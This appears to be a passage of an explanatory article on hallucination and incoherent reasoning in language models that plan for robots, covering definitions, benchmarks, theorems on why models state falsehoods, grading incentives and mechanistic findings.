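# Hallucination and incoherent reasoning in language models used to reason about the physical world

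## What hallucination and incoherence are, and how they reach a robot

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also used in robotics to turn instructions in ordinary words into plans for a robot. Two known faults of these models, hallucination and incoherence, can therefore affect what the robot does. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the model's input or the observed scene. Incoherence is contradiction between repeated answers to the same question, within a single answer, or between the reasoning a model writes and the answer or action that follows.

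One household request can show both hallucination and incoherence. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot planners, describes a user telling a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher when the kitchen has no dishwasher. A language model that fails to reconcile the instruction with the room may still include a dishwasher in its plan. The robot may then leave the knives loose in a cupboard or push at a wall where the controls should be.

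The dishwasher in that plan is a hallucination. Suppose the plan also includes these steps: open the dishwasher, place the knives in the rack, close the door, pick up the knives from the counter. The steps contradict each other whether or not the kitchen has a dishwasher, because the robot cannot place knives it has not picked up. Suppose also that the software steering the arm, aiming for the missing rack, generates a path straight through a cupboard door, which no arm can follow. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this an action hallucination, meaning a generated movement that breaks physical laws or the constraints of the scene, for instance by passing through a solid obstacle or exceeding the limits of a joint.

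### The model and its training

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. To write a sentence, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again, without observing the physical world at any step.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Developers show the network text and adjust it to predict what comes next. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the amount of text at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code repositories and web pages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

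Post-training covers the later stages of training. Developers tune the model on worked examples, on human judgments about which answers are better, or on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers are easy to check. Much of a chatbot's familiar manner, including its readiness to help, comes from these stages.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Breaking a problem into smaller steps helps with harder tasks. However, the model produces the chain by the same repeated token prediction as any other output, so the chain can contain false statements and can fail to match the final answer.

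Many robots use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. The definitions above apply unchanged to VLMs.

### Two senses of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summarization then used it for statements that the source document did not support, even if they were true. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a document, the term spread to factual errors. Both senses, *unsupported by the input* and *false about the world*, are still in use.

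An answer can be true without agreeing with what the model has received, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the input. In the paper's converse example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, but it agreed with everything the model had received.

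Bang and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for departures from the input or the training data, and to treat the Tokyo answer as a separate problem, factuality, because the remedies differ. Abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or asking for help, instead of guessing, keeps out invented content but doesn't teach the model anything. Supplying current documents can correct an outdated fact. The point about remedies is sound, but the narrower definition leaves out too much for a machine that acts. A robot that follows last year's floor plan into a new glass partition does the same damage whatever its training data contained. Both senses are therefore needed here, and it matters which one a given measurement uses.

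Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who reports hallucinations has to state the reference that fixes what is true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false by that reference. The reference is the document for a summary and the state of the surroundings for an agent. In their example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page that offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click a submit button that does not exist. They distinguish this from a planning error, in which the agent understands the page correctly but chooses a poor action.

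Chakraborty and colleagues use a definition of this type for robots. A scene has a set of objects, and each object has a set of allowed states. An output $y$ counts as a hallucination, $H(x,y)=1$, if it mentions any object outside the scene or any state that is not allowed. The test is strict enough that "washing machine" counts as an error if the scene's list says "washer".

It also compares the output with a list, which can be wrong. If the camera misses a real dishwasher behind an open door, a plan that names the dishwasher is unsupported by the input, even though the dishwasher is there. If the vision software labels a white cabinet "dishwasher", a plan to load it is faithful to the input but wrong about the kitchen. Only the second error puts the knives in the wrong place, and making the language model more faithful to its input would not prevent it.

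### Three kinds of incoherence

**Between repeated answers.** General-purpose systems still produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a measure for this. It splits a model's error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the steady lean of the answers in one wrong direction and variance is their scatter, and it defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Take a shelf 90 cm high. A model that answers 80 cm every time has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 80 cm half the time and 100 cm the other half is right on average and has a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1. The total error is the same. A robot with the first model misses the shelf in the same way every time, which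 a technician will notice and can correct. The second robot is harder to diagnose.

A model can contradict itself within one answer. In a plan, the contradiction usually concerns preconditions. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that make decisions for embodied agents, distinguishes two forms with the example of releasing a book. If the robot has never grasped the book, the plan is missing a step. If the robot grasped the book earlier but has since put it down, the steps are in the wrong order. Contradictions also occur in the chain of thought. Chakraborty and colleagues show traces in which small models write that a washing machine is absent from the list of objects and then continue as if it were there.

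**Between the reasoning and the action.** A robot can act wrongly even when its written reasoning is flawless. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between the plan a robot model writes and the physical outcome of the movements it generates. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a case in which a robot model wrote a mistaken claim about the state of its grasp. The researchers corrected the claim and the intention that went with it, but the movements the model generated barely changed. In that case, reading the robot's reasoning would have been a poor way to supervise its movements.

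Hallucination and incoherence can occur separately. A model that places the missing dishwasher "to the left of the sink" in ten answers out of ten is consistent but wrong. A robot is incoherent if it correctly writes that the mug is on the left and then reaches to the right, even though its statement was true. Incoherent reasoning can also lead to a correct conclusion. Suppose a model has to judge whether an arm with a limit of 1 kg can lift four glasses of 300 g each. It writes that the glasses weigh 900 g together, that the limit is 1 kg, and that the load is therefore too heavy. The load is too heavy, because it actually weighs 1,200 g, but this conclusion contradicts the model's own figures. The model would still get full marks on a test that scores only the final verdict.

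Something close to this has been measured in driving models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared ways of training models that write out their reasoning. Training that rewarded closeness to the correct path cut the average distance error from 6.1 to 4.2, the lowest among the methods the paper tabulates in full. The share of cases in which the reasoning and the chosen action passed the paper's overall consistency check also rose, which suggests that accuracy and consistency are at least somewhat related, but it rose from 28 percent to only 43 percent.

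Hallucination and incoherence are not entirely separate. When two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, although the contradiction does not show which. Statements that agree with each other can still be false.

### From the camera to the motors

An embodied system is a robot or simulated agent that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. The language model is one component of the system, and hallucination and incoherence enter at different points.

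The first stage is *perception*, in which software recognises objects in camera images. The software can miss or mislabel an object, and the mistake carries through to every later stage.

The *scene description* is the information that perception passes to the planner. In the systems that Chakraborty and colleagues study, it is a text list that gives each object, its current state and the states it could take, such as a cabinet that is closed and could be open. A planner that reads only text has no other information about the room. Grounding means tying a model's words to what is actually present and possible in its surroundings. It depends on the list being correct and on the model's output being consistent with it.

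The *planner*, usually a language model, turns the instruction into goals or steps. In the same systems, it writes goals in a formal notation. A goal can specify the state of an object (the dishwasher is on) or a relation between two objects (the knives are inside the dishwasher). At this stage the model can invent the dishwasher or write steps that contradict each other. Later modules use the goals without checking them, so these errors propagate.

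The robot then has to turn each step into motion. It can use a library of *skills*, which are ready-made routines such as "grasp" or "open", or a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Some systems, such as *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), combine a VLA that moves the robot with a planner that does high-level reasoning about the physical world. Action hallucinations and the mismatch between a written plan and the movement both arise at this stage. According to *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026), most VLAs generate actions from learned correlations without explicitly checking whether the result is physically admissible.

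Soh and Lim assume that the model receives all the scene information the task requires, and still derive conditions under which it must sometimes generate impossible movements. Their test covers every position along a movement, so a path that clips the counter fails even if it ends safely. They also define plan hallucination more broadly, as any sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal. Liu and colleagues would class many of those failures as planning errors rather than hallucinations, so hallucination rates computed under the two definitions are not comparable.

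The *motors* come last. They carry out the commands that reach them, and have no access to the reasons.

Then the cycle repeats. *VagueBench* (2026) writes it as $z_t = f(I, o_t, h_t)$. At step $t$, the planner $f$ takes the instruction $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the history so far $h_t$, and produces the plan $z_t$. Executing the plan yields the next observation and a longer history. The loop gives the system a chance to discover that the dishwasher is missing, but if the history falsely records the knives as loaded, it can also carry that error forward.

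Some robots also use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will be observed next if the robot takes a given action. A world model can hallucinate without producing any text. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) describes a case in which a robot's model predicted a closed door when the door was open, and the robot acted on the prediction and got stuck.

### What changes when the output is a movement

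A user who reads a chatbot's advice to load a dishwasher she doesn't own will ignore it, which makes her an unplanned safeguard. In a robot, the language model's output goes to the next module instead. Unless someone has built a check between the two, the output takes effect before any person sees it.

The facts at issue are also different, because the training text mentions Tokyo and Paris countless times but never the contents of this kitchen this morning. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that some researchers think language models lack what humans gain from handling the world, because the models learn passively from text without feedback from experience. This objection applies less to models that also train on images, but they have not seen this kitchen either. They have strong expectations about what kitchens contain, and *3D-VCD* (2026)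 finds that models which reason about three-dimensional scenes often follow such expectations and affirm objects that are plausible in text but absent from the room.

A robot's mistakes can also be harder to correct than a wrong sentence, because some actions, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone. *PhysReflect-VLA* points out that small errors matter more too, because in tasks that involve contact they can accumulate into an irreversible failure. Soh and Lim add that a model that is very capable on average can still occasionally produce a nonsensical action, and that deployment at scale multiplies the risk. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous, a robot that handles fifty requests a day would produce a dangerous plan about every three weeks, and a thousand such robots would produce fifty a day.

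For the knives, the right response was to make no plan and tell the user why. To do that, a model must be able to abstain. Preferably it is also calibrated, meaning that its stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the plans it rates at 90 percent should work. When the model abstains, the knives stay on the counter. Whoever decides what to trust a language model with in a robot, whether an engineer, a buyer or a safety officer, must judge whether that is acceptable. The decision is rarely a plain yes or no. It may be reasonable to let a model name the goal but not judge whether the goal is possible, or to let it plan for towels but not for knives.

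## Why language models state falsehoods

Some hallucinations come from false statements in the training text, such as conspiracy theories, which a model can learn and repeat. Others have different causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would still produce falsehoods after training on error-free text, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* that April and adds an experiment on four commercial models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anyone can check their mathematics, but outsiders will find it harder to verify their claims about what drives developers.

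The preprint opens with a question about Kalai himself. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### Generating text and judging it

Generating only valid text should be at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid, because the model must in effect reject every invalid candidate. Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that a model that would judge validity poorly must also generate errors, provided its probabilities match the training text in a sense explained below.

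Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, made up of $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text is a sample from a probability distribution $p$ that assigns errors zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that a text it generates is an error.

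The judging task, called the *is-it-valid* test, is to label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

A language model can serve as the judge because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The share of test texts that this judge labels wrongly is the misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The theorem is

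$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model and the training distribution. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$. It is zero when the model generates texts from $\mathcal{T}$ exactly as often as the training distribution does.

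The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge wrongly accepts an error when the model's probability of generating it is above the threshold, $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The test spreads half its weight evenly over the errors, so each accepted error adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the misclassification rate. The same error adds its full probability to the model's error rate, which is more than twice as much.

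The judge also wrongly rejects any valid text at or below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30 percent of the training distribution. Half of the test examples come from that distribution, so these rejections add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. The model must then generate texts at or below the threshold about 30 percent of the time, give or take $\delta$. Little of this output can be valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts and each one at or below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Together, these valid texts have a probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and everything else the model generates at or below the threshold is an error.

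Suppose, for example, that the training sample does not include a certain woman's birthday, and the plausible texts are the 365 sentences that each give her a different date. One is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the date, the model gives each sentence a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly and the true date incorrectly, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

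### Why the mismatch is small after pre-training

The bound has force only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pre-training makes it so. Pre-training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right],$$

which is large when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Now multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number $s$, and rescale so that the total is still 1. Near $s = 1$, the loss changes at the rate $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, whose size is exactly $\delta$. If the model puts 70 percent of its probability above the threshold and the training distribution puts only 60 percent there, $\delta$ is 0.1 and a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will have made it by the time training settles.

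The requirement is weak, because a model that has learned nothing and gives all texts the same probability also has a $\delta$ of 0. Kalai and colleagues compare it to asking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Some evidence suggests that real models meet stricter versions. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pre-trained model's probabilities match its success rate well. The match is worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

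The theorem allows a model that never errs. If "I don't know" is added to the valid texts in the birthday example, a model that always gives that reply has an error rate of 0. But it puts all its probability on a text that never appears in the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can avoid errors only by departing from its training distribution or by becoming good at telling valid texts from invalid ones.

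The result assumes that the set of texts is finite, that every text is clearly valid or clearly an error, and that the training distribution is free of errors. The version for questions and answers also assumes that the training text contains dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They expect higher error rates where the training text contains errors or where users' questions differ from those in it. The theorem does not depend on the type of network or on the model writing one token at a time.

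The bound is also useless for some questions that matter to a robot. "Is the drawer open?" has one right answer and one wrong one, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1 and nothing remains on the right-hand side. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with $C$ options, exactly one of them right, and no option to abstain:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G}).$$

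Here $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any threshold judge built from that family of models can reach. For a yes-or-no question, the error rate is at least $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$. For example, one old type of model predicted each word from the previous two. It could not tell whether "out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it comes too early in the sentence, so it was wrong at least half the time.

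### Facts that appear once

The theorem links errors to whatever makes judging hard. Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help someone guess the next one. For facts of this type, Kalai and colleagues derive an error rate from a count. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each a question and a response, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of questions that the training text answers exactly once. The *singleton rate* is $\text{sr} = |\mathcal{S}|/N$.

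Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people whose obituaries appeared in a local paper. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, is 2/10, or 20 percent. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A high singleton rate suggests that the source covers many people who have not yet appeared. Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but it becomes accurate in a large corpus.

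A model has no way to work out the birthdays it has never seen. The proofs that accompany *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* make this precise with a thought experiment. Since the trained model cannot depend on an answer that was missing from its data, one may imagine choosing that answer at random after training has finished. On such questions the judge does no better on average than a coin toss. The singleton rate estimates how often they come up, and with a probability of at least 99 percent

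$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - r_N ,$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The term $r_N = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the training data grow.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this as the rule that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pre-training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. "About 20 percent" is safer, because the formula's correction terms lower the bound. With $\delta$ at 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 19 percent for a billion training examples, but only about 8 percent for a million.

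Under this rule, the errors fall on facts that the training text never mentions. The rule uses once-mentioned facts only to estimate how common the unmentioned ones are, and a model may memorise every once-mentioned fact. The same theorem includes a method that nearly attains the bound. The method memorises every answer in the training data, and on unseen questions it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. So for facts without a pattern, the singleton rate is close to the best that a pre-trained model can do while $\delta$ stays at 0.

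Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns. The rules that govern familiar words also govern most new ones, so a good model rarely misclassifies a spelling. No rule connects France to Paris, but the training text repeats such facts so often that the singleton rate for capitals is practically 0, and the bound no longer requires any errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets to illustrate the role of patterns. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given millions of labelled pictures, but no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to predict the pets' birthdays, even from pictures labelled with them.

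Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Kalai and colleagues also note that the singleton rate does not explain invented references, which have been a prominent type of hallucination. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other works' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Invented references do not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate, but they must have another cause. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

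Counting letters is another failure of this kind. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The model isn't missing any knowledge, since the word is in the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to tokens, because the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a chain of thought, spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes, including problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time and questions unlike anything in the training text. For example, a model that has mostly seen other versions of the riddle can give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

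### Why post-training does not remove the errors

Post-training reduces hallucination, and in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint, Vempala sees no reason in principle why it could not eliminate hallucination. The explanation for why some hallucination persists concerns how models are scored.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being correct. For example, a model that guesses "10 September" whenever it doesn't know a birthday gets a point on about one in 365 such questions, while a model that abstains gets none.

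Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

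The choice of score can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and declined 63.2 percent. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. When researchers told both models that abstaining earned nothing and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to declining to guess rather than to weaker factual recall.

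This establishes that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they are the main reason hallucination persists, which also depends on how companies work. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers effectively optimise for these scores when choosing data, designs and algorithms, but their paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI itself acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive could also operate alongside other obstacles, such as a model's inability to distinguish its guesses from its other answers.

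### Putting a price on errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being correct can expect

$$c \cdot 1 - (1-c)\,L$$

points if it gives the answer. This exceeds 0, the score for abstaining, when $c(1+L) > L$, which means

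$$c \;>\; t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty the threshold $t$ is 0, so any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, 3 gives 75 percent, and 9 gives 90 percent. (The preprint mistakenly pairs 75 percent with a penalty of 2.) Offering $t$ points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error creates the same incentive, because the two scales differ only in their zero point and unit.

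The right penalty depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake in a student's revision notes. For a robot, $L$ could be set by comparing the damage from a wrong action with the value of a right one. If breaking a glass is as bad as 19 successful deliveries are good, the robot should carry the glass only when it is more than 95 percent likely to succeed.

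The researchers say a question has an *open rubric* if it states its own scoring rule. In February 2026, they tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran the test with the plain question and then with a rubric attached, for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

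The mean scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1 were as follows, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Plain question, penalty 0 | Plain question, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
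| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On plain questions scored by accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score. For GPT-5 it removed roughly two thirds of the wrong answers and about one in seven of the right ones, but accuracy reflects only the loss of right answers. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, a different safeguard picked the better of two answers, so a small gain from the second attempt is not surprising.

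At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that the share of correct answers among the answers a model gave was below the threshold. At the penalty of 9, answering was worthwhile only above 90 percent confidence, yet each model was right less than 90 percent of the time that it answered. According to Kalai and colleagues, abstentions rose with the threshold in all cases but one, though not enough to prevent the negative scores.

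These results come from default settings and rather obscure trivia questions, and the researchers do not present them as a ranking of the models. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A robot's designer is in a better position than a chatbot's user, since the designer writes the standing instructions and can specify how serious a mistake would be. However, the scores at 3 and 9 are a reason not to rely on that instruction alone.

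### What happens inside a model

The statistical argument treats the model as a table of probabilities and does not explain how a network comes to answer one question and decline another. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have looked for the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model learns its strategies in training instead of being programmed with them, and that these strategies are inscrutable even to its developers. The researchers therefore traced how *features* inside the network affect one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a famous person or the idea of a state capital.

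Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer are active whenever the model replies as an assistant. They stay active when a name is unfamiliar, but a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge to answer, because recognising the name still suppresses the default.

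The researchers found some evidence of this in a real error. When asked to name a paper by a particular author, the model recognized the author's name and answered without having the title. The researchers could also make the model respond as if it had information it lacked, or decline a question it could have answered, by changing the activity of the features for known and unknown answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that these features affect the behaviour.

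This evidence comes from one model, and the researchers chose the examples because their method worked on them. They report many prompts for which the method gave no satisfactory explanation. It is also unclear whether the mechanism amounts to much self-knowledge. It may only estimate, from how familiar the name is, whether an answer is likely to be available.

"Dishwasher" is among the most familiar words a household robot's model will encounter, but that has no bearing on whether a particular kitchen has one. The Anthropic work did not examine models that plan for robots, but if similar mechanisms operate in them, they would be especially likely to answer questions about common appliances when they should abstain.

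### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues cite several researchers, including Xu and colleagues (2024), who have argued that no language model can be free of hallucination. One standard proof of such a claim starts by numbering the questions and all the models that a computer program could list, assuming each model always gives some reply. It then defines the correct reply to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct reply to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, however much data or computing power it uses.

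The proof is sound, but it establishes less than "inevitable" suggests. It gives no error rate, and the question a given model fails on may be one nobody would ask. It also counts "I don't know" as wrong, because that reply differs from the one defined as correct, so a model that always abstains fails even though it has stated no falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues also summarise work on breadth by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either sometimes generate invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. This is closer to a practical problem, since users want models that can say many things, but it does not rule out a model that keeps to a narrower range and makes no errors within it.

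Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Their counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI argues more generally that no model will reach 100 percent accuracy, because some questions will always be unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

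The counterexample settles the question in principle, but it does not show that a model with broad abilities can recognise which questions to decline. A system that declines nearly everything would be useless in a kitchen. OpenAI argues that recognising one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether its answer is right. A planner for household tasks is more like the second model, because its knowledge of kitchens is extensive but general. The negative scores in the open-rubric experiment suggest that models in this position still answer too often.

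Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "calibrated." Kalai and colleagues write that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated, which seems to contradict the usual advice that a robot's model should be well calibrated. Their measure of miscalibration, $\delta$, compares how often the model generates certain texts with how often they occur in the training distribution. Calibration in the ordinary sense compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model that abstains more often than the people who wrote the training text has a large $\delta$, but it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Ordinary calibration doesn't rule out hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and always gives its confidence as 0 percent is perfectly calibrated.

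The proofs can also use "hallucination" in a narrow sense. The result on once-mentioned facts extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala (2024). *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier work defines a fact as anything the distribution of documents contains, true or not. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The newer theorem works with any division of texts into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that it covers both common senses of the word, because a false statement cannot be supported by training data that is entirely true.

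### Facts about the physical world

The theorem and the experiments concern text, so applying them to physical facts is an inference. If it holds, models should be able to learn general physical regularities as patterns, as they do with spelling. People have described falling objects in countless ways, but one pattern covers them all, so a model can learn that an unsupported cup falls and apply this to a cup that no text has mentioned. A model may still make errors about such regularities if the training text leaves things out or the network represents them badly, but the argument does not imply that these errors are unavoidable.

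The contents of a particular room are more like the birthdays that the training text never mentions, so a larger corpus or a larger model would not supply them. Under the earlier framework, even a true statement about where a mug is would count as a hallucination, because no document contains it.

The result on once-mentioned facts assumes that every possible answer is equally likely. This assumption suits birthdays better than kitchens, whose contents are far more predictable. Suppose nine in ten of the kitchens that a robot works in have a dishwasher. A planner that always assumes there is one will be right 90 percent of the time without looking, and wrong in every kitchen that lacks one. This predictability lowers the error rate, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because a buyer who tests the planner in typical homes may be impressed by its average accuracy.

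Some physical facts, such as the load limit of a certain gripper, may appear in only one manual. A pre-trained model may have memorised the limit, or the limit may not have been in its training data, and the model's answer will look the same in both cases. The designer can supply the manual so that the model reads the number instead of recalling it.

A camera image likewise puts the missing fact about the room into the model's input, where the model can in principle read it. The model can still misread it, as the letter-counting errors show for text, and the vision software can misreport it. But an image of the whole kitchen can show whether there is a dishwasher, which the training text cannot. If the robot has not yet captured one, the planner should request it or report that the answer is unknown.

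## Why a model's reasoning contradicts itself

A model with the right image or manual in its input can still misuse it, or use it correctly in one answer but not in the next. Each kind of incoherence has a different cause, so fixing one may not fix another.

### Why repeated answers differ

At each step, a language model produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. At higher settings, a model that gives two answers about the same probability will produce one on some runs and the other on the rest.

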